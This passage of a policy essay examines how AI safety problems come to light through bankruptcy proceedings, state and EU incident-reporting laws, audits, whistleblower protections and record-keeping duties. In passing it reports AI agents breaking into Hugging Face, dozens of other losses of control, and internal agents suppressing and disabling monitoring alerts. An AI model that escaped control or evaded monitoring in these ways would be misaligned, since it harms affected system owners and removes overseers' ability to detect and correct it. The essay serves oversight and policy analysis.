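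A lender with a right to a company's cash has even more control. Once a bankruptcy begins, the company usually needs the lender's consent or a judge's permission to spend that cash, and the two sides negotiate a budget. The hospitals might want $3 million to examine Tern's safety tests, but lenders expecting a loss would probably object, as First Brands' lenders did when the examiner asked for more money. Viola Credit took most of Builder.ai's cash before the bankruptcy began, leaving very little for any investigation.

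National security would be a stronger reason for secrecy at a leading developer than at Character.AI. Corvane might have classified government contracts that a trustee without a clearance could not read, and its test results might describe how to attack a power grid. A judge could seal only those records, but a government agency that depended on Tern might also object to disclosing the dates of the tests or the names of the executives who approved the release. A bankruptcy judge may be reluctant to overrule the agency.

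Logs could also disappear because storing them costs money. A trustee can ask to abandon property that burdens the estate, and trustees regularly get permission to destroy old records. Builder.ai owed Amazon $85 million and Microsoft $30 million for cloud services, according to TechSpot. Bankruptcy generally stops such suppliers from collecting old debts, but it does not make them store data indefinitely for free. The hospitals could object to deleting logs they needed for their claims, but nobody would have the same reason to object to deleting logs of near misses.

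### Who ends up with the model

A bankrupt developer's estate includes its models, even dangerous ones. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are files that someone can copy and run elsewhere. Lawyers are unsure how to treat them. Baker Donelson warns that restrictive licenses, or the need for a regulator's approval, may make weights and training data impossible to transfer. Lowenstein Sandler notes that a company using another developer's model through an online service owns only a limited license, so that company's bankruptcy would not put the model or the developer's records up for sale.

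Corvane does own Tern, but some of what keeps it safe is outside the weights. Staff run the filters, watch for misuse, close accounts and protect the files from theft. They also know which attacks have worked before. A company running out of money tends to lose these people just as outsiders are inspecting its assets. The Illinois Attorney General reports that the only employee Character.AI's November contract required the buyer to hire was the company's top lawyer. A buyer could choose to hire others, but it could also get the weights and the test results without anyone who remembered what the results meant.

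Character.AI's models are probably not very dangerous in a buyer's hands, since the company had been adapting models that anyone could download. Its users' chats are much more sensitive than the weights. At a leading developer, the weights could be more sensitive than the chats, because they might give the buyer hacking abilities that the developer had decided to restrict.

Judges approve bankruptcy sales mainly on whether there is a sound business reason and whether the price is the best available. The government can block some foreign purchases on security grounds, but an American buyer with poor security would not face that review. Judges have some room to protect the public. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that Character.AI wanted to hide who was financing Smirks and Pangs, arguing that disclosure could expose an investment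 strategy. The judge made disclosure a condition of letting the company open the bidding, and Character.AI named the investment firm Octave Advisors, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

Deleting a model would prevent anyone from misusing it, and federal regulators have ordered deletion before. Jones cites a 2022 order requiring WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy models it had built with young children's data. Deletion may be the right remedy for the children, but it would also destroy evidence, because nobody could repeat a safety test on a deleted model.

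### The ombudsmen bankruptcy law already has

Bankruptcy courts can appoint an independent consumer privacy ombudsman when a company wants to sell customers' personal information. If the company's policy forbids giving that information to outsiders, the sale must either comply with the policy or go through a review. In that review, the ombudsman advises the judge on what customers could lose and how to protect them, and the judge considers whether the sale would break other laws.

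The genetic-testing company 23andMe went through this process after it filed for chapter 11 in March 2025, holding DNA data on about 15 million people. Its ombudsman, the law professor Neil Richards, wrote a public report of more than 200 pages. More than two dozen states sued to stop 23andMe from selling the data without each customer's consent. In June a judge approved a $305 million sale to TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's founder, without requiring that consent. TTAM promised to keep the existing privacy policy and to let people delete their data. Customers got useful protections and a detailed account of what was for sale, but an ombudsman's job is to assess the sale, not to investigate how the company handled data in the past.

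Character.AI argued that its policy already allowed it to transfer users' data. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the US Trustee's office called the policy "ambiguous" and asked for an ombudsman. At the end of October, the judge only encouraged the company to consider one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The US Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson as ombudsman on 18 November, less than two weeks before the auction. Her review covers "AI-related assets and platform operations" as well as chats, according to a release from North Carolina's attorney general quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). This scope is unusually close to a review of the AI itself, though her job is still to advise on privacy.

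Character.AI had excluded the accounts of under-18 users from the sale by the time it announced the winning bids. The ombudsman may have contributed to this decision, but 42 attorneys general had also objected. The exclusion might not protect a 19-year-old's chats from when she was 16, or the chats of a child who had lied about her age.

Hospitals and other health care businesses get a different kind of ombudsman in bankruptcy. Within 30 days of the filing, the court must order the appointment of a patient care ombudsman unless it finds that patients don't need one. The ombudsman monitors the quality of care, reports at least every 60 days, and must alert the court immediately if care is getting significantly worse. This role is closer to what an AI developer's bankruptcy would need, because it puts someone inside a failing organization to watch for danger while creditors pursue their claims.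 Character.AI let users confide in "therapist" and "physician" characters, but that probably doesn't make it a health care business, and Corvane certainly isn't one.

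## Rules that would bring safety problems to light earlier

Lawsuits and bankruptcies usually don't reveal what a company knew until something has gone badly wrong. Reporting duties, audits and limits on secrecy could reveal it sooner. A rough test of any such rule is whether it would have shortened the time to disclosure in the cases already described, and for whom.

| What the company had or knew | Date of internal knowledge | Date of public knowledge | Time to disclosure |
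|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Murati found that Altman's account of legal advice on a DSB review did not match the lawyer's | By November 2023 | May 2026 | About 2½ years |
| Meta: staff asked for parental controls on AI companions and did not get them | Early 2024 | January 2026 | Nearly 2 years |
| Tesla: its servers held the Key Largo crash data | April 2019 | Summer 2025 | About 6 years 3 months |
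| OpenAI: its agents had broken into Hugging Face | July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | Under 3 weeks |
| OpenAI: fifty or so other losses of control | Various dates | A total in November 2026, without details | Still running |

The end dates are more certain than the start dates. Tesla says it did not realize it had the crash file, so its period starts when its servers confirmed receipt, whether or not any employee noticed. Ilya Sutskever's deposition had revealed part of the DSB story some months before Mira Murati's testimony. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) dates OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face to 21 July. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, so it may have known for only a few days by then.

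That disclosure was quick partly because the victim had already gone public. The last row is a harder test. Smalley reported that California alleges OpenAI refused to give even the state detailed information about "the full universe of incidents known to the company." A good reporting rule would reveal incidents that outsiders don't know enough to ask about.

### Which incidents count

California, New York and Illinois regulate developers of frontier models, which their laws define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year have the strictest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework and, when they release a model, publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial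 Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) largely copy the Californian act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. The table compares the three states' rules on incidents with the EU's.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
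| Report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public learns about incidents | Yearly anonymous totals from 2027 | Yearly anonymous totals from 2028 | Yearly anonymous totals from 2029 | No routine publication |
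| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The deadlines matter less than the definition of a "critical safety incident," which is nearly identical in the three states. Four things count:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results.
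- A catastrophic risk comes true. This means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or gets hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

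The Hugging Face intrusion probably fits none of these categories. It injured nobody, as far as is known, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion. The fourth category comes closest, but an agent that exploits a software flaw to escape is not obviously deceiving its developer. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 53, considers the gap a mistake. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI also asked California for a stronger law in August. New York's and Illinois's shorter deadlines would not have helped, because they apply only to incidents that meet the same definition.

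The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was broader. It counted a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as a safety incident if the episode was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. A break-in by hundreds of agents looks like such evidence. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. That version brought some key definitions into line with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary.

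The cases suggest a simpler trigger, which is that an agent entered a computer system without the owner's permission. A developer can often check this in its logs without estimating the risk of a catastrophe. The developer should also have to tell the owner. Data-breach laws require a company whose systems were broken into to notify the people affected, but they generally require nothing of the intruder, presumably because nobody expected the intruder to be a company that could be made to report.

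None of the three acts would have revealed the dispute over Meta's AI companions, since sexual conversations with minors are not a catastrophic risk under their definitions. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to publish how they respond to users who mention suicide. From July 2027, they must also report how often they referred users to crisis services. Neither requirement would have exposed a decision to leave out parental controls.

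### Too many reports, or too few

Officials could handle reports of eighty incidents at one of the largest developers. The usual objection to a broader definition, that it would overwhelm them with trivial reports, might hold for a rule that covered every forbidden web page an agent opened.

Federal rules on car crashes are a useful comparison. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required carmakers to report certain crashes within days if driver-assistance software was on shortly before impact. NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold details, and it has withheld a great deal at Tesla's request. Companies are also asked to list the data they have, including data sent from the car. If the rule had existed in 2019, Tesla would have had a strong reason to look for the Key Largo file immediately, more than five years before a hacker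 found the other copy. In 2025 NHTSA narrowed the requirement, dropping some minor crashes. AI regulators could likewise start with a broad rule and then cut the reports that prove useless.

The cost to small firms is a weaker objection to these particular laws. Any developer that trains a frontier model must report critical incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in revenue face the penalties. Filling in an incident form also costs far less than training a model with 10²⁶ operations.

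### Who gets to read the reports

All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. A better definition would therefore mainly help officials learn of incidents sooner, while everyone else waited for a yearly total without company names.

This secrecy can even hide whether a developer has complied. According to Boone, California's complaint notes that OpenAI said in early October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents did this deceptively and outside a test, the episode comes closer to California's fourth category than the Hugging Face attack did. But outsiders can't look up whether OpenAI filed a report.

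A new incident report might explain exactly how an agent got into a hospital's network before the hospital has fixed the flaw, which is a good reason to keep the report private at first. That reason weakens with time. Security researchers often give a software company ninety days to repair a flaw before they publish it, and a state could release incident reports on a similar schedule, with the dangerous details removed.

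Even states may not be able to see one another's reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York share confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. A state like Alabama might then learn of an incident without issuing a subpoena. The public would not learn of it any sooner unless one of those states sued.

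### Enforcement so far

American enforcement has barely begun, and California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 yet. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including for the danger of losing control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the accusation is right, OpenAI could owe up to $1 million per violation, because SB 53 penalizes a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. The first page of the California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI cites the unfair competition and nuisance laws instead of SB 53. Unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices in general, so a breach of SB 53 could still become part of that case.

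New York is still staffing its AI oversight office, which got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November. The oversight office can write regulations, so it could at least clarify what counts as deceiving a developer.

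All three acts forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They also forbid large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Corvane's false sentence about its biological-weapons tests is the kind of statement these rules cover. The state would not have to find an injured customer or a misled investor, but it would still have to discover that the sentence was false.

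### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

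The five-day category includes cyberattacks, so the Hugging Face intrusion fits it much better than it fits the American definitions. OpenAI could still dispute whether European law covers an experiment with an unreleased model in the United States. OpenAI told the public about this attack within days or weeks, so the rule would matter more for the incidents it has not described, if they were serious enough to count.

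European fines are also much larger. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly sales, a 3% fine is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. But the reports go to officials who have a duty of confidentiality, so people who read system cards in Europe learn little more than those in California.

### Outside auditors

A ban on false statements works only if somebody compares the statements with the records. Illinois will require this comparison from 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, goes further than the California and New York laws by making large developers hire an independent auditor.

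The auditor must check every year whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency reports, and must describe any material deviations. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for this, including full versions of documents the developer published with redactions. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Within thirty days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

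An audit like this could have caught the problem at Corvane. The auditor would have compared the system card of 1 March with a test log that ends on 10 March, and the public could have read about the mismatch a little over a year after the launch at worst, rather than thirty months later. In the DSB episode, an auditor would probably have found a completed form and moved on, because GPT-4 Turbo did go through the review, according to Murati. An annual check of procedures is unlikely to uncover whether a chief executive gave a colleague a false account of legal advice.

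To protect trade secrets and security, the developer can make auditors read documents on its premises and restrict their notes, which largely addresses the worry about leaks. The developer also has a lot of control because it decides what to redact, and even the state gets a redacted copy. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as it safely can, but the act gives the auditor no separate right to tell the public that the redactions are excessive.

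The audit also doesn't directly cover the duty to report incidents to the state. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as First Brands did, but a competent auditor should still notice a log that contradicts a system card.

### Employees who report problems

Employees are often the first to know about a safety problem. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against "covered" employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

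Large developers also need an anonymous internal reporting channel. People who use it get monthly updates, and officers and directors see the reports at least quarterly, except those that accuse them. This might have helped OpenAI's old board, which heard about the DSB dispute from a memo by a director who had not checked it. Under current law, a safety employee who learned that a model had not received a review promised in the framework could report it directly to the attorney general.

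The protection is narrow, though. The Meta employees who wanted parental controls would probably not qualify, and SB 53 does not mention telling a journalist. Illinois has similar rules but leaves out California's provision on the burden of proof. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers, so employees there depend on the state's general labor law. Of the whistleblower rules described here, only European law can protect an employee who speaks publicly, either after the authorities fail to act or when the danger to the public is imminent.

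### Access by agreement

Some developers now give outsiders access to their work, though no law requires it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six people from METR had roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what METR publishes but can't veto publication. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it had signed agreements with four organizations that study AI systems: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

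These assessors could learn things that no state form covers. An assessor at OpenAI in November 2023 might have asked Sam Altman and Jason Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo in the same week and compared their answers while both still remembered the conversation. But the agreement would have to cover how executives approve releases. An assessor hired to study a model's behavior might never hear of the dispute.

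Access also seems to speed up publication. METR published its account of the Hugging Face agents within about six weeks of the first public report, whereas the Tesla plaintiffs needed years to recover one file. But because of redactions, readers of METR's work on Anthropic's research speed-up learned its conclusion without seeing most of the best evidence for it.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is a little generous, because a bank examiner has a legal right to see the bank's records, even when the bank is in trouble, while METR depends on an agreement with the company it is examining. However, METR can publish its reports, and bank examiners' reports are normally secret.

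The weakest point in OpenAI's terms is probably the company's power to ask for delays. A two-week delay to fix a security hole is sensible, but an open-ended one could last until the model is obsolete. A fixed limit on delays would help, as would a right for assessors to announce that the company has asked for a delay. METR already has a comparable right to disclose that Anthropic redacted something.

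### A duty to keep test and release records

An auditor can check a system card against the test logs only if the developer has kept them. Companies generally have to preserve evidence once they expect a lawsuit, and the new state laws add little to that duty. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years, and Illinois requires developers to keep the full audit report while a model is in use and for five years afterward. None of these laws expressly requires developers to keep the underlying test results.

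New York's 2025 bill would have required large developers to record their specific tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and to keep those records until five years after the model went out of use. The final act left this requirement out. Kierans and colleagues have separately proposed standard safety documentation for frontier developers, borrowing from fields such as nuclear energy and aviation software.

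The cases suggest that a short list of records would be enough:

- test results, with dates and the exact version of the model
- release approvals, with the reasons and any dissent
- monitoring alerts, and what staff did about them
- the incident log

Keeping these records would make the other rules much harder to evade, though it would not speed up disclosure by itself. Corvane could still let the engineer's message disappear after thirty days, but it would have to keep the log showing when the tests ended.

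The strongest objection is that people write less candidly when they know a court may read their words. They might also move to disappearing messages. American brokers must keep their staff's business messages, but many employees used private apps anyway, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on financial firms for this since 2021. It therefore seems better to focus on logs and formal approvals than on chat, because machines write most of the logs and a developer needs the approvals to run its own release process.

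Wendy Wagner worried that companies facing liability would choose to learn less. Similarly, a developer might run fewer tests if it had to keep every result. Published frameworks limit this risk, because a developer that has promised a test has to run it or break the promise. Storage costs are manageable if the duty to keep records covers only results and flagged episodes, but complete transcripts of everything thousands of agents did could be enormous.

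### Evidence that lawyers already have

Sometimes people outside the company have the evidence but can't share it, as when Brooke Melton's parents had to keep the ignition-switch evidence confidential. In 2016 NHTSA made a nonbinding recommendation that protective orders and settlements in vehicle cases always let the parties give safety information to the agency.

Something similar could work for AI with little effort. The families suing OpenAI in San Francisco could ask for one extra paragraph in the protective order, allowing their lawyers to send evidence of danger to the attorney general. Judges approve most orders that both sides propose, so a standard clause could spread quickly if companies accepted it. They might well resist, since the attorney general is suing OpenAI too. Trade secrets would be reasonably safe, because the attorney general's office already handles confidential reports.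 In the Meltons' case, the state could have learned of the danger through such a clause years before the public did, which might have saved lives.

The federal Sunshine in Litigation bills would do more. Congress has considered versions since the 1990s without passing one, and Senator Herb Kohl and Representative Jerrold Nadler were among the main sponsors. Under the bills, a judge could restrict access to discovery material only after finding that it was not relevant to public health or safety, or that a specific and substantial interest in secrecy outweighed the public's interest. Some versions also protect a party's right to give information to regulators.

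Federal judges have objected that they would have to make these findings before anyone had read the documents, which is a fair complaint in a case with millions of pages. The clause for regulators avoids this problem because nobody has to decide in advance which pages are dangerous.

Florida has had its own Sunshine in Litigation Act since 1990. It forbids judges to issue orders that conceal a "public hazard" and makes agreements that do so unenforceable. News organizations can challenge such orders and agreements. But the law covers only hazards that have already caused injury and are likely to cause more, so test results for a dangerous model that has not yet hurt anyone would fall outside it. Texas has a court rule better suited to AI. It presumes that even unfiled discovery material is open to the public if it concerns a probable harmful effect on public health or safety, and it does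 not require an earlier injury.

The Character.AI settlement shows the limits of these laws. Megan Garcia sued in a federal court in Florida, where a state law on secrecy is less certain to apply. Even if it applied and a judge considered the app a public hazard, the law would only stop the company from enforcing silence about the danger. Someone who has the documents would still have to be willing to speak.

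A little evidence suggests that companies would not settle less often if they could not buy silence. In 2002 the federal judges in South Carolina largely stopped sealing settlements, and one of them, Joseph Anderson, later told Congress that the number of trials had not gone up. The rule applied only to settlements filed with the court, so companies could still make private deals, and the experience is weaker evidence of what a complete ban would do.

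### Safety records when a developer fails

Theranos gave prosecutors a copy of its database that nobody could open, then took the original apart. To prevent a similar loss, a rule could require AI developers to give a public agency a complete copy of their test results, approvals and incident logs within days of filing for bankruptcy, and the agency should check that the files open. This is an inference from the Theranos case, not an existing proposal for AI.

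Bankruptcy law already limits when patients' medical records can be destroyed. If a bankrupt health care business can't afford to store them, the trustee has to give notice, wait a year for patients or insurers to claim them, and then offer them to the appropriate federal agencies before destroying them. Congress could write a similar rule for AI developers' records.

States might achieve part of this on their own. In *Midlantic* (1986), a case about contaminated waste oil, the Supreme Court held that a trustee can't abandon property in violation of a state law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. Lower courts have often read the decision narrowly, and old log files are a less obvious hazard than toxic waste. But a state that required developers to keep safety records would at least have an argument against a trustee who wanted to delete them.

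Someone also has to be paid to read the records. The examiner at First Brands ran out of money because lenders controlled his budget, even though he was investigating fraud against lenders. A safety examiner would need a budget that creditors could not cut. American regulators make owners of nuclear plants set money aside in advance for closing them down, which could serve as a model. New York and Illinois already charge large developers for the cost of running their AI laws, so a way to collect the money exists. If ten developers paid $1 million each, that would cover the $10 million total that the First Brands examiner wanted. An AI examiner might need more, to pay for computing time and people who understand the tests.

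The court could appoint the safety examiner within thirty days, as it does with the ombudsman for patients. The examiner would report on whether the company ran the tests it claimed, what warnings its executives received, and whether the weights were secure enough to sell. Dangerous details could go to a government agency, while the dates and decisions went into the public file. Creditors would have less reason to object if the examiner's funding came from outside the estate, although findings that strengthened victims' claims could still reduce what other creditors received.

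A sale would also expose a gap in the state laws. They regulate whoever trained a frontier model, so, read literally, they might not require a company that bought Tern's weights and only ran them to give the state a safety framework or incident reports. A newly formed buyer might also fall below the $500 million revenue threshold because it had no revenue in the previous year, unless it had large affiliates. New York and Illinois require a new disclosure statement when ownership of a frontier model changes, which may alert them to the sale. Until legislatures close the gap, a bankruptcy judge could approve a deal on the condition that the buyer adopt the seller's safety framework and keep its records, much as 23andMe's buyer promised to keep the company's privacy policy.
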